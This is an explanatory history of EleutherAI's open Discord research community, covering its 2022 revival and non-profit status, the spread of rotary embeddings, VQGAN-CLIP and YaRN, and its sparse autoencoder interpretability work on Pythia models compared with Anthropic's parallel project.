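Biderman thought the immediate task was to get people to organise work on the server again. She opened a channel, #interpretability-over-time, for Pythia, a set of models for studying how language models change during training. She persuaded Komatsuzaki to run a project on improving T5, an earlier Google language model, in another channel, and Katherine Crowson to run one on image generation in a third. The projects were meant to give visitors something to watch. EleutherAI wrote that even members who joined no project had come partly to be around people who did.

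At least one important recruit, Nora Belrose, arrived this way. She heard from a friend about research in the Pythia channel, joined, and took over an unfinished interpretability project. She expanded it into several projects with EleutherAI's computing power and volunteers. The original channel soon became so crowded that the organisers set up a separate section of the server for interpretability.

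Biderman also helped current and former core members find funding to work for EleutherAI part-time, and Stability AI gave support that the retrospective calls critical to the revival. The public channels and the funding came at the same time, so nobody can tell how well either would have worked without the other.

In early 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute. EleutherAI wrote in its announcement that most contributors could not sustain advanced research on top of a forty-hour working week. By then, more than twenty regular contributors were working full-time on research. Leahy and Black stepped down as leaders, and Leahy joined the board. Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit took over management and promised to keep the server open to everyone.

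Purohit told The NonProfit Times that forming a non-profit had allowed EleutherAI to receive funding from companies such as Hugging Face. TechCrunch's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit* also lists Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Lambda Labs among the backers. Biderman told TechCrunch that a paid staff could take on longer projects than volunteers could. It could also apply for computing power on a larger scale. In a statement to a US Senate forum on AI, Biderman said that EleutherAI, the Canadian institute Mila and LAION shared a major grant of time on the US government's largest supercomputer.

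By the end of 2022, EleutherAI had less reason to train the biggest model it could. GPT-NeoX-20B was tied with two others as the sixth-largest freely available model, and the largest matched GPT-3 in size. Members turned to the research they had wanted the models for, such as studying how models learn.

In 2026 the community on the server is still fairly small. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* reports more than 200 monthly active members, 150 community researchers and 30 countries. EleutherAI has also distributed over $1 million to community projects, giving them the kind of help it once needed from Google and CoreWeave.

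Integrating newcomers has proved harder than it seemed in 2022. Members have since noticed that many people arrive wanting to help, often without research experience, and that the server had no way to involve them. In response, EleutherAI started a summer program in 2025.

### How much did openness explain?

Phang and colleagues attribute EleutherAI's success "in large part" to doing research in public. The best evidence is the people who joined from outside. Purohit heard about the group on another Discord server in August 2020, watched for a while, and later became one of the institute's three leaders. Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate, started as a lurker and became one of three lead authors on the GPT-NeoX-20B paper. Ten of that paper's 17 authors were not authors on the Pile paper. A private group of friends would probably never have met most of these people.

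These stories come from EleutherAI's own retrospectives, which quote people who stayed, and nobody recorded how many left or why. Horace He, a co-author of both papers, wrote that many people offered to help and that those who stuck around shared only an interest in AI research.

Some of the help came through the finished models rather than the open discussions. Brown first encountered EleutherAI's work when he ran GPT-Neo on his own computer, and then worked for a company that used its models. CoreWeave wanted a model to offer its customers. A group that published its models but held its discussions in private might have attracted both.

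Computing power determined model size much more directly. The table lists each release's named authors and hardware source, and shows how often the same four people appear.

| Release | Size | Named authors | Black, Biderman, Gao and Leahy among them | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, January 2021 | 825 GiB of text | 12 | All four | Google's program, for evaluation |
| GPT-Neo, March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters | 5 | All four | Google TPUs |
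| GPT-J-6B, June 2021 | 6 billion parameters | 2 | None | Google TPUs |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, February 2022 | 20 billion parameters | 17 | All four | 96 CoreWeave GPUs |

Leahy called computing power the biggest bottleneck, and the GPU shortage supports his view. In mid-2021 the server had willing volunteers and working code, but the big model still had to wait for GPUs from CoreWeave. Expertise was also scarce. Leahy estimated that when EleutherAI began, only a few dozen people in the world really knew how to build such models, nearly all of them at large companies.

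Author lists are only a rough guide to who did the work, but they suggest that a few people did most of it on most projects. The same four names appear on three of the four releases, and GPT-J has only two authors. Stronger evidence comes from the summer of 2022, when projects led by EleutherAI almost stopped even though anyone could still join the server and read its channels. By then, two of the four had gone to Conjecture, a third had joined OpenAI, and the fourth was busy with BigScience. An open server could find replacements for people who left, but they needed a project to join, and someone committed had to be running it.

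Openness therefore explains the range of people who worked on EleutherAI's projects better than it explains the models' size. It may also have saved EleutherAI after the slump, since Belrose and others found the revived projects through the group's public channels. But building a large free model didn't require an open server, since BigScience trained BLOOM, which is about the size of GPT-3, without one.

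## Two methods that spread through EleutherAI's server: rotary embeddings and VQGAN-CLIP

Two methods that EleutherAI members worked on in spring 2021 became widely used elsewhere. Rotary embeddings came from a Chinese blog, and VQGAN-CLIP, a way of making images from text, began with a member of the server. The GPU shortage that held up EleutherAI's largest model mattered much less for this kind of work, because trying out a new method usually takes far less computing power than training a model with 20 billion parameters. One person can often add a method to existing code in an evening and see within days whether it helps.

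### Rotary embeddings

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query and another called a key. It multiplies queries by keys to calculate how much each token should affect how it processes the others. These products don't depend on word order, so designers have to add information about position. GPT-3 learned a separate list of numbers for each position in the text, which is an *absolute* method. Google's T5 adjusted each product according to the distance between the two tokens, which is a *relative* method. Absolute methods are simpler and faster, but relative ones often give better results.

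Jianlin Su, who writes the Chinese blog kexue.fm, wanted the advantages of both. In *Transformer Upgrade Path*, posted on 23 March, Su (2021) required the product of a query at position m and a key at position n to depend on the two lists and on the distance m − n, but not on m or n separately. He found that rotation meets this condition. The method treats a list of two numbers as an arrow on a flat surface and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to its token's position. If the query and the key are both (1, 0) and each position adds 30 degrees, the query at position 2 turns by 60 degrees and becomes (0.5, 0.87), and the key at position 1 turns by 30 degrees and becomes (0.87, 0.5). Multiplying the first numbers together, then the second numbers, and adding the results gives 0.87. If both tokens move one position later, the query becomes (0, 1) and the key (0.5, 0.87), and the product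 is still 0.87 because the arrows are still 30 degrees apart.

Real models use much longer lists. Su divided each list into pairs of numbers and turned each pair at its own speed. The first pair turns by about 57 degrees per token, and the last turns thousands of times more slowly.

Su had tested the method only on Chinese text. His model, RoFormer, scored 69.79% on a long-document task with inputs of up to 1,024 tokens, and 68.29% with inputs of up to 512. He wrote that this was the only suitable Chinese task he had found for long texts, and invited readers to run their own tests or suggest others.

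EleutherAI's members took up Su's suggestion within weeks. Their English post, *Rotary Embeddings: A Relative Revolution*, gives 18 April as the date they consulted his blog. It also cites a new preprint by Su and his colleagues, but it was the blog posts that had made the members curious to test the method. EleutherAI wrote that the method had already attracted wide interest among some Chinese researchers and that the post was meant to introduce it to everyone else.

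Many members first asked how rotary embeddings differed from the sinusoidal method in the original transformer, which also uses sines and cosines. According to the post, the older method adds a term to each number separately, while Su's multiplies and mixes the numbers in pairs.

The members then added rotary embeddings to four codebases: GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX, Mesh Transformer JAX (which Ben Wang used for GPT-J), and x-transformers (Phil Wang's library of transformer variants). Using several codebases mattered because many published improvements to the transformer work in their inventors' code but fail in other people's. The main tests compared three ways of giving a model position information and kept everything else the same. The figures below are *validation losses*, which measure how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on, so lower is better.

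| Model size and training text | Learned absolute positions | T5's relative positions | Rotary embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 150 million parameters, 30 billion tokens from the web | 2.809 | 2.801 | 2.759 |
| About 1.5 billion parameters, 8 billion tokens from the Pile | 2.240 | 2.223 | 2.173 |

The larger model also learned about 30% faster with rotary embeddings than with learned absolute positions, and 10–20% faster than with T5's method. The members estimated that the extra calculation added 1–3% to the running time after they optimised the code. They also tried rotary embeddings in Performer, a design that avoids multiplying every query by every key. The loss fell sharply, though not to the level of an ordinary transformer.

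A journal referee would probably have asked for more evidence than the post provides. It gives a single figure for each setting, with no estimate of variation between runs, and reports good results against three other methods without giving any numbers. The model sizes are also inconsistent, since the text gives 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Still, rotary embeddings performed better at both sizes and in two separate codebases, which is better evidence than one larger gain in a single codebase.

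The post has eight named authors and reprints no chat messages, so it doesn't show who brought Su's work to the server or which early attempts failed. The server probably helped most by having the maintainers of several codebases in one place. Su would have needed to know who they were to e-mail them individually.

Readers of the post didn't need to join Discord. The post included the derivation in English, working code in two programming frameworks, and two ready-made references, one crediting Su and his co-authors with the method and one for the post itself.

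### How far rotary embeddings spread

EleutherAI used rotary embeddings in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* applied them to speech in July 2021. Google used them in PaLM in 2022, and Meta used them in LLaMA in 2023. EleutherAI later named all four language models among those that had made the method popular.

Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, call rotary embedding a core component of modern transformers for language, images and 3D data. They are more concerned about the computing time it takes than EleutherAI's members were. They argue that the usual code wastes a noticeable amount of time splitting and rejoining lists of numbers, especially with images, and they propose a faster version that gives the same results.

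It is hard to tell how much of this spread was due to the server. The link to GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B is direct, since people who wrote the post also worked on those models. Engineers at Google and Meta could have learned of the method from the post, from GPT-J's code, or independently of EleutherAI from Su's preprint. EleutherAI very likely sped up adoption among English-speaking researchers. Su, who invented the method, recalled in kexue.fm's *The Road to Transformer Upgrade* that he had thought the idea would be fun to try and was surprised by how well it worked and how many people took it up.

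### VQGAN-CLIP

In January 2021 OpenAI announced DALL-E, which made images from written descriptions, but did not release it. The company did release CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP can't draw. VQGAN, a separate image generator, can turn a grid of numbers into a picture but doesn't accept written instructions. Katherine Crowson had the idea of using CLIP to steer VQGAN. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, describe the process:

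1. VQGAN turns a random grid of numbers into a meaningless image.
2. The program makes many altered copies of the image by cropping, flipping and recolouring it and adding specks of noise.
3. CLIP converts each copy and the user's text into lists of numbers, and the program measures how far apart they are.
4. The program works backwards through both networks to find which small changes to the grid would bring the image closer to the text, and makes them.
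5. The program repeats this about 400 times.

Only the grid changes, and the weights of both networks stay fixed. Averaging over many altered crops gives a steadier signal than using a single image. To edit a photograph, the user starts from the photograph instead of random numbers.

Nobody had to train a new model, so the method cost almost nothing to try. Members shared it as a notebook on Google Colab, a free service that runs code on Google's computers through a web browser. They kept its memory use below 11 gigabytes so it would fit on the GPUs available to free accounts. Phang and colleagues report that the notebook led to many variants and tweaks. A user could copy it, change a line, see the new picture and share the altered copy.

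Most of the people who developed the method further used notebooks instead of ordinary code repositories. Crowson and colleagues learned from talking to users that many didn't consider themselves programmers and had no suitable computer. Some used the method in ways its inventors hadn't planned, stopping the process early, painting over parts of the unfinished picture by hand, and restarting from the edited version.

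People on the server could make images without a notebook. A member called BoneAmputee built BATbot, which took text descriptions from anyone in #the-faraday-cage and generated images from them on spare GPUs. One request took 8 minutes and 36 seconds. By July 2021 the bot had made more than 35,000 images, according to EleutherAI.

The #art channel, until then mostly a place for obscure German memes, filled up with pictures and advice on how to word prompts. A member called jbuster noticed that adding "3d render" to a prompt worked well, and correctly guessed that "unreal engine", the name of a program for video-game graphics, would look great. Others soon picked up the trick. EleutherAI's explanation is that CLIP had learned from captioned pictures on the internet, where captions that mention the Unreal Engine tend to go with very polished images.

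A chat channel suits this sort of discovery well because the test takes minutes, everyone can see the result, and the next person can try a different phrase straight away. But people mostly post the pictures they like, so even thousands of pictures don't show how often the method fails or whether another method would do better.

Crowson and colleagues tried to measure this by asking people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well images matched 12 descriptions. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6. The best of its three rivals, a small version of OpenAI's GLIDE, averaged 3.3, even though the researchers used the best of five images from each rival and only the first from VQGAN-CLIP. They also tested the effect of each kind of altered copy and found, for example, that random noise helped separate the foreground from the background.

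The ratings don't show that VQGAN-CLIP was better than DALL-E, although the paper claims this in its conclusion. OpenAI had refused the researchers access to DALL-E and the full GLIDE, so they used an independent imitation of DALL-E and the smaller models OpenAI had released. They also chose the 12 descriptions themselves, drawing on long experience with such systems. EleutherAI was more modest in its second retrospective, calling its CLIP-steered systems "clearly worse" than models like the original DALL-E but far cheaper.

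VQGAN-CLIP was also slow. On a fast GPU, it took about three minutes to make an image, while the small GLIDE model took under ten seconds. But training GLIDE had taken about 19,200 GPU-hours, and Crowson and colleagues calculated that it would use less total compute than VQGAN-CLIP only after about 384,000 images. VQGAN-CLIP was therefore the better choice for a hobbyist making a few dozen images.

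### A paper one year late

VQGAN-CLIP had been public since April 2021, but the paper appeared in April 2022. EleutherAI joked that this was "a tad late" and gave no reason. Probably, hardly anybody needed a paper, since users already had the notebook and the bot, and the people who could have written it were busy with newer methods. Publishing also required comparing the method with rivals and testing its parts one by one, which was slow work and of little use to people who only wanted to make pictures.

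The method had also improved between its first month and the paper. An earlier way of adjusting the grid was too slow for interactive use and gave muddier images. Daniel Kornis developed a penalty on large numbers in the grid, which reduced unwanted textures.

By the time the VQGAN-CLIP paper came out, other researchers had replaced the written description with sound, used the method to design materials, and swapped VQGAN or CLIP for networks of their own. More than a dozen commercial apps offered it, and a sample of them had together run it over 10 million times, according to the paper. The paper could therefore cite outside use as evidence, which is rare for a first publication. It credits Crowson with the idea and acknowledges Ryan Murdock, who had independently developed a very similar technique at the same time but not released it.

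CLIP-guided diffusion took even less time to develop. On 19 July 2021, OpenAI released several *diffusion models*, which make an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. OpenAI had trained them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. EleutherAI recalled that OpenAI was willing to release the models because it believed they couldn't draw anything outside those categories. Six days later, Crowson, who posts as RiversHaveWings, had a program in which CLIP nudged the image towards a written description while the diffusion model removed the noise.

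Crowson already knew how to steer an image generator with CLIP, so she mainly had to replace the generator. The server had a bot and an audience ready, so members could try the result at once. It's unclear from EleutherAI's account how much the conversations on the server helped her in those six days, and she might have been just as fast alone. The episode does show a weakness in OpenAI's reasoning, because the company had apparently assessed the models by themselves, and outsiders combined them with another network that OpenAI had released.

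### YaRN and longer texts

A model that uses rotary embeddings and was trained on passages of 2,048 tokens works badly on longer ones, because some pairs of numbers turn to angles that did not occur in training. This limitation became pressing in 2023, when hobbyists running Meta's LLaMA on their own computers wanted it to handle longer documents without expensive retraining. In *YaRN*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) combined several solutions that people had first posted online, and gave an unusually clear account of where each came from.

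The first came from a hobbyist, kaiokendev, who described it in notes on a personal web page. Researchers at Meta published the same idea in a paper at almost the same time, and Su wrote about that week for his Chinese readers in kexue.fm's *Transformer Upgrade Road*. The method squeezes the positions together. To read 8,192 tokens with a model trained on 2,048, the program divides every position by four, so token 8,000 gets the angles previously used for token 2,000. The model then needs a little extra training. However, neighbouring tokens now differ by only a quarter of a step, which blurs the fast-turning pairs that help the model distinguish them.

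Bowen Peng, posting as bloc97, proposed a fix on Reddit that left the fastest pairs almost unchanged and slowed the others progressively, applying the full squeeze only to the slowest. This "NTK-aware" method worked much better than plain squeezing on models with no extra training. Jeffrey Quesnelle, posting as emozilla, then suggested on Reddit that the program increase the squeeze only as the text grew beyond the original limit, so that performance on short texts would not suffer.

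After extra training, however, Peng's method did worse than plain squeezing, because it still pushed some pairs slightly beyond the range of angles used in training. Peng posted a correction as a pull request, a proposed code change, to Quesnelle's public GitHub repository. The correction counts how many full turns each pair makes over the length of text used in training. For the LLaMA models, it squeezes pairs that make less than one turn, leaves alone those that make more than 32, and blends the two treatments for pairs in between. YaRN combines this method with a small adjustment to how heavily the model weights the best-matching tokens.

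The YaRN paper mentions no step that took place on Discord. Peng and Quesnelle listed Nous Research as their affiliation, and a third author, Honglu Fan, listed EleutherAI. EleutherAI's blog has a plainer explanation of the method, which also mentions only Reddit and GitHub. The authors may well have talked on a chat server between posts, but every step they credited took place on the open web. YaRN is therefore good evidence for public, informal collaboration but weak evidence for what Discord added.

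Large companies were using related methods before the paper came out. Peng and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen 7B used Quesnelle's version, and that Meta's Code Llama used Peng's proposed way of slowing the pairs under a different name. They don't establish whether Meta took the method from the Reddit post or developed it separately.

The paper's main addition was a comparison of all the methods under the same conditions. Extending LLaMA 7B to 32,000 tokens with YaRN took 128 GPU-hours of training, against the 640 that Meta's researchers had used to reach 16,000 by plain squeezing. Two rounds of training extended Llama 2 to 128,000 tokens. On MMLU, an exam in many school and university subjects, the original LLaMA 7B scored 35.7 and the version extended with YaRN scored 30.0. Peng's earlier correction, without the last adjustment, scored 32.7, and plain squeezing scored 25.9. A user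 with mostly short texts would therefore have had a reason to keep the original model, despite the paper's claim that YaRN has "no downsides".

### From a message to something others can cite

*YaRN* cites two Reddit posts, a pull request and kaiokendev's notes, all of which any reader can open on the web. Only members can open messages on EleutherAI's server, so somebody has to copy a finding to the open web before outsiders can follow a citation to it.

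Biderman posted about the tests of rotary embeddings on Twitter, and Phang and colleagues cite her tweet in their paper. Phang and colleagues also describe using EleutherAI's blog to record findings that nobody planned to turn into a paper, partly so that others couldn't later publish them as their own, though they admit that this doesn't always work.

Only some of the server's messages are copied elsewhere. jbuster's guess has a named source only because EleutherAI reprinted the message in a light-hearted anniversary post, though its date and wording would mean nothing to most researchers. Nobody reprinted the discussion of rotary embeddings, which influenced far more models. Crowson and colleagues thank BoneAmputee by username, and then "the thousands of people" who used the method and sent feedback. Most of those people's suggestions are now either part of the method or forgotten, and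 readers can't tell which from the paper.

Writing for outsiders also takes work that members can skip when they post in a channel. People in #art could see that a picture looked good, but readers of the paper needed something to compare it with. Members who had watched the rotary tests could ask Ben Wang what settings he had used, but outsiders needed the settings and code in the post. The delay depended on how much of this work there was and who wanted it done. The rotary post took a few weeks, because members needed the tests anyway before they put the method into their own models. The image-makers didn't need such tests for their own work, and their paper took a year.

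Text on the web can also lead readers back to the server. A later post from NovelAI, *Why random rotations are good for RoPE*, describes a problem with using rotary embeddings for images. A model that concentrates on one pixel also gives unwanted weight to the rest of that pixel's row and column, forming a cross. Jerry Xiong found that the cross disappears if the program measures positions along randomly chosen directions, and the post explains why. At the end, the author directs readers to EleutherAI's Discord to discuss it.

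## Interpretability and alignment research on open servers

People who tried rotary embeddings or VQGAN-CLIP could tell within days, sometimes minutes, whether the method worked. Interpretability researchers seldom get such a clear answer. If they find that one part of a model responds to dollar signs, they still have to check what else it responds to and whether the model uses it. But they can do much of this work on small models with a single GPU, which suits volunteers. From late 2022, after the slump, EleutherAI put much of its energy into interpretability.

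### Pythia and the tuned lens

Pythia, Biderman's set of models for studying training, let researchers compare how small and large models learn. She had pursued the idea for nearly a year when EleutherAI released the models on 16 December 2022, in sizes from 19 million to 13 billion parameters. Within a week, two papers had cited them and a dozen people had written in. EleutherAI gave much of the credit for finishing the work to Shivanshu Purohit and Hailey Schoelkopf. Biderman had met Schoelkopf through BigScience, which used an invite-only workspace.

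The tuned lens took longer to finish. A language model passes text through a series of layers and turns the numbers from the last layer into a prediction of the next token. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist had earlier devised the *logit lens*, which applies this final step to a middle layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Its predictions from early layers are often gibberish, partly because different layers can encode the same information differently. The *tuned lens* applies a small trained correction to each layer's output before making the prediction.

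Igor Ostrovsky, nostalgebraist and Biderman developed this version early in 2022. Then Ostrovsky started a company, the others were busy, and the project stalled. Nora Belrose took it over when she joined the server. The work that grew out of it included a project on detecting "deceptive-like" behaviour in models.

A newcomer could therefore revive a project that its founders had left unfinished. But Biderman, one of the three original developers, was still there to explain it, and EleutherAI's account doesn't mention whether Belrose learned what she needed from old messages, the code or Biderman. Belrose wrote that she "definitely couldn't have done" her work there without EleutherAI's computing power and volunteers.

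By the end of 2022, nearly a dozen people were writing papers for the Pythia project and for another project, which studied how to get models to reveal what they know. The server's new interpretability section made it easier for each team to follow its own discussion than in the crowded original channel, but visitors had more channels to look through. One of its channels, #unsupervised-interp, became the meeting place for a project on sparse autoencoders.

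### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because many of them respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Anthropic researchers had earlier proposed an explanation called *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons. Researchers call such a pattern a *feature*. Superposition works as long as only a few of the concepts occur at a time.

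Robert Huben, who joined the project, gave an idealised example in *Explaining Taking Features Out of Superposition*. If the model's internal state is the sum of twice the "royal" feature, half the "male" feature and three times the "young" feature, it represents something like "prince". Researchers see only the total, however. If 512 features share a list of 256 numbers, many combinations give the same total, so ordinary algebra can't identify the right one. The problem becomes much easier if only about five features are active at once.

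A *sparse autoencoder* is a small, separate network that looks for such combinations. Given a list of numbers x from inside the language model, it first works out how active each feature is, and then rebuilds the list from the active features:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of M is one feature, and c holds the activity of every feature. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b sets how strong a signal has to be before a feature counts as active. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

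‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy. The second adds up the activity of all the features, so training pushes most of them to zero. Researchers choose α to balance accuracy against the number of active features. They don't specify which concepts the features should represent, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature means.

*(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, by Logan Riggs, gives a real example of how a sparse autoencoder breaks down a language model's activity. At the end of the text "Let u be f(8). Let w", most of the autoencoder's features were zero, and it reconstructed the model's activity mainly from two features, one that detects the letter w (strength 4) and one that detects "Let" followed by a variable (strength 7).

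### A public copy of a company's experiment

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge first tried this at Conjecture, Leahy and Black's AI safety company. In late 2022 they reported online that their autoencoder recovered the features well from artificial data, where they knew the right answer, but struggled with a real language model. *Minor sparse coding update* added more promising results from a tiny model, which they obtained mainly in January and February 2023.

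Because Conjecture owned the code, Hoagy Cunningham and Riggs wrote their own version, repeated the experiment on artificial data and put their code on GitHub so that others could test and extend it. In *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, they thanked Sharkey for answering their questions and mentioned two other replications, one by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic.

About two weeks later they repeated the work on a small language model they had trained for about nine hours on four consumer graphics cards. They also found that the diagonal stripes in the original report's charts came from a flaw in the code, which divided the penalty on active features by the total number of features. When they removed this division, the stripes became vertical, and they could use the same α for autoencoders of very different sizes. In *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*,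 they invited readers to join a thread on EleutherAI's server and asked for a few thousand dollars to pay a commercial language model to interpret the features.

Riggs posted his 600 features in July 2023, after applying the method to Pythia-70M, the smallest Pythia model used in the project. He examined one feature in detail. It responded strongly to dollar signs that open a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting system for mathematics, and weakly to "$100 billion tariff". The response fell sharply when he added "sold" before a dollar sign and grew when he added mathematical words, so the feature seemed to be mostly about formulas. He then checked 70 features more quickly, at about two minutes each.

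That month Cunningham replaced these personal judgements with an automated score. In *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, he reported that in one part of the model, the new features at first scored no better than the plain numbers the model already used. He traced this to the test, which mixed passages that strongly activate a feature with random ones. A vague description such as "numeric values" was enough to tell the two kinds of passage apart, even when it could not predict which words the feature responded to. When he scored the two kinds separately, the new features did better on both.

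### What the researchers found

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published the full results that September in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, mainly in the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. This list has 512 numbers per token in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. They trained the autoencoders on 5 to 50 million of these lists, collected as the models processed text from the Pile. One training run took less than an hour on a single GPU.

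OpenAI's researchers had devised the automated score. GPT-4 read five passages that strongly activated a feature and described the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity in ten other passages, half of them chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means the description is useless. The first five features in one autoencoder scored between −0.11, for a feature described as "actions performed by a subject or object", and 0.57, for one that mostly detects the number 5.

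These scores are modest, but on average they were far higher than those of other methods in the early layers of Pythia-70M. The advantage shrank in later layers, with an older statistical technique doing about as well by layer 4 and the autoencoder hardly better than the other methods in the final layer. The researchers thought the test might be partly to blame, since people can often explain a late feature best by its effect on the model's output, which GPT-4 didn't see. They used the mixed passages for their main comparison, despite Cunningham's trouble with them in July, but also ran it with random passages only. Those scores were much lower, but the autoencoder still scored higher than the other methods, especially in the early layers.

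They also tested whether the features affect what the model writes. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should answer "Bob". The researchers replaced Bob with Vanessa in a second run, copied feature values from that run into the first a few at a time, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the Vanessa sentence. They needed to copy fewer features than with principal component analysis, a standard way of breaking data into parts. Removing a feature that detected certain apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to write the "s" that follows in words such as "let's".

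However, the autoencoders missed a lot of the information that the model needed. When the researchers replaced the numbers in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's copy, the model's *perplexity* (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between) rose from 25 to 40. The method also worked less well on the neurons inside the layers, where many of the autoencoder's features never became active.

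### What the channel contributed

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, a post accompanying the paper, directed readers to the #unsupervised-interp channel, where the researchers were discussing their work. Readers could ask Cunningham about the automated scores, Aidan Ewart about the Alice and Bob test, or Logan Riggs about individual features. The project took three main researchers four months, by their estimate. Riggs repeated the invitation in a separate list of research ideas, and one reader replied that they would love to get involved and would make contact on Discord.

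Much of the work took place outside Discord. The researchers kept their code on GitHub and published interim results on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites that, unlike Discord, anyone can read without an account. Readers also criticised the work there. One LessWrong commenter listed seven earlier works and pointed out that the paper had no section on related research. One of the researchers admitted to "a big hole in my knowledge", and the paper now has a related research section that cites three of the seven works.

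CoreWeave provided GPUs for the project through EleutherAI, and OpenAI gave GPT-4 credits. Cunningham worked on the project during SERI MATS, an AI safety training program, and charitable funds supported Riggs and Huben. Sharkey, who had left Conjecture for Apollo Research, was a co-author. The researchers thanked Belrose, Neel Nanda and others for advice but did not say whether the advice came through Discord.

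EleutherAI had made the models and assembled the text, and it arranged the GPUs and provided a place to talk, so its contribution to the project is clear. The value of the conversations is much harder to judge, because the posts don't link any particular idea or correction to a message in the channel. Cunningham and Riggs started from Conjecture's public report, and they might have managed with a private chat and the same equipment.

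### Anthropic's parallel project

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023, weeks after the Discord group's paper. Bricken and colleagues called the group's work a "parallel investigation" with very similar themes and cited its forum posts individually. They also credited Sharkey and his co-authors with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches.

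| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Named authors | 5 | 24 |
| Language models | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have many layers | Models with a single layer |
| Part of the model | Mainly the residual stream | The layer's 512 neurons |
| Lists of numbers used to train an autoencoder | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Features per autoencoder | 1,024 in the main comparison | 512 to 131,072 |
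| Source of text | The Pile | The Pile |

Anthropic trained its autoencoders on at least 160 times as much data, and its researchers thought the features became sharper as the amount grew. They also found a way to deal with features that never become active, the problem that had held up the Discord group's work on neurons, by periodically resetting them during training to match data that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly. The researchers found closely matching features in two language models trained from different random starting points. The median correlation was 0.72 for these features, compared with 0.46 for the closest neurons.

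The Discord group studied deeper and more realistic models, while Anthropic studied a much simpler one more thoroughly. A small group could keep up because the basic experiment cost little and others had already paid to train Pythia. It could not have covered Anthropic's range of sizes on the same budget.

Both teams benefited from publishing. Anthropic's earlier work on superposition had prompted the Conjecture report, which Cunningham and Riggs then copied. Anthropic trained its language models on the Pile and found a group of features for IRC transcripts, presumably because the Pile includes Ubuntu's chat logs. After Anthropic's paper came out, a reader urged Riggs to add the paper's method for resetting inactive features to the group's code, and Riggs replied that he wanted to include Anthropic's "tricks".

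### The method in 2025 and 2026

By May 2024 Cunningham was working at Anthropic. He co-authored *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. According to the paper, a major worry had been whether the method would work on models of that size. The Discord group's own paper appeared that year at the machine-learning conference ICLR under its original title (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024).

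Labelling the features also became cheaper. EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 with its open-source program would cost about $1,300 using a free model or $8,500 using one of Anthropic's, compared with around $200,000 using earlier methods.

A readable description is weaker evidence than it first seemed, though. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders can find readable features even in a model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Readable features in a trained model may therefore partly reflect the text it is processing or the autoencoder itself. The researchers suggested explanations but left open which was right. The finding weakens the automated scores, but it doesn't undo the Alice and Bob test, which measured the features' effects on the model's answers.

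Researchers are still looking for better ways to measure and explain the features of sparse autoencoders, as in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), and trying to make the autoencoders more reliable, as in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026). Both 2026 papers cite the Discord group's work. The one on reliability also cites *Transcoders beat sparse autoencoders for interpretability*, in which Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, one of whom had advised the project, argue for a replacement. A transcoder predicts the output of part of the model from its input, instead of copying the activity at one point.

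Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic extended transcoders to work across several layers. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* tested that version on GPT-2 Small to see whether it would recover a mechanism that others had already worked out. Leo Gao, who had moved from EleutherAI to OpenAI, tried another approach there with Rajaram and other colleagues. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they forced most of a model's weights to zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections to follow.

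The open group and the companies have also become less separate. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has Biderman as a coauthor, along with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities.

### A server for beginners, a Slack and the reading groups

EleutherAI's interpretability channels were open to beginners but not designed for them. The founder of another server explained the need for it in *Creating a Discord server for Mechanistic Interpretability Projects*. Many people had applied to AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program, to work on interpretability, and 46 had listed the same project, on how transformers search, as their first choice. The camp could not take them all, partly because too few people had offered to lead projects. The founder thought anyone with basic computing skills could learn enough to contribute,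 and set up the server so that people could form their own teams.

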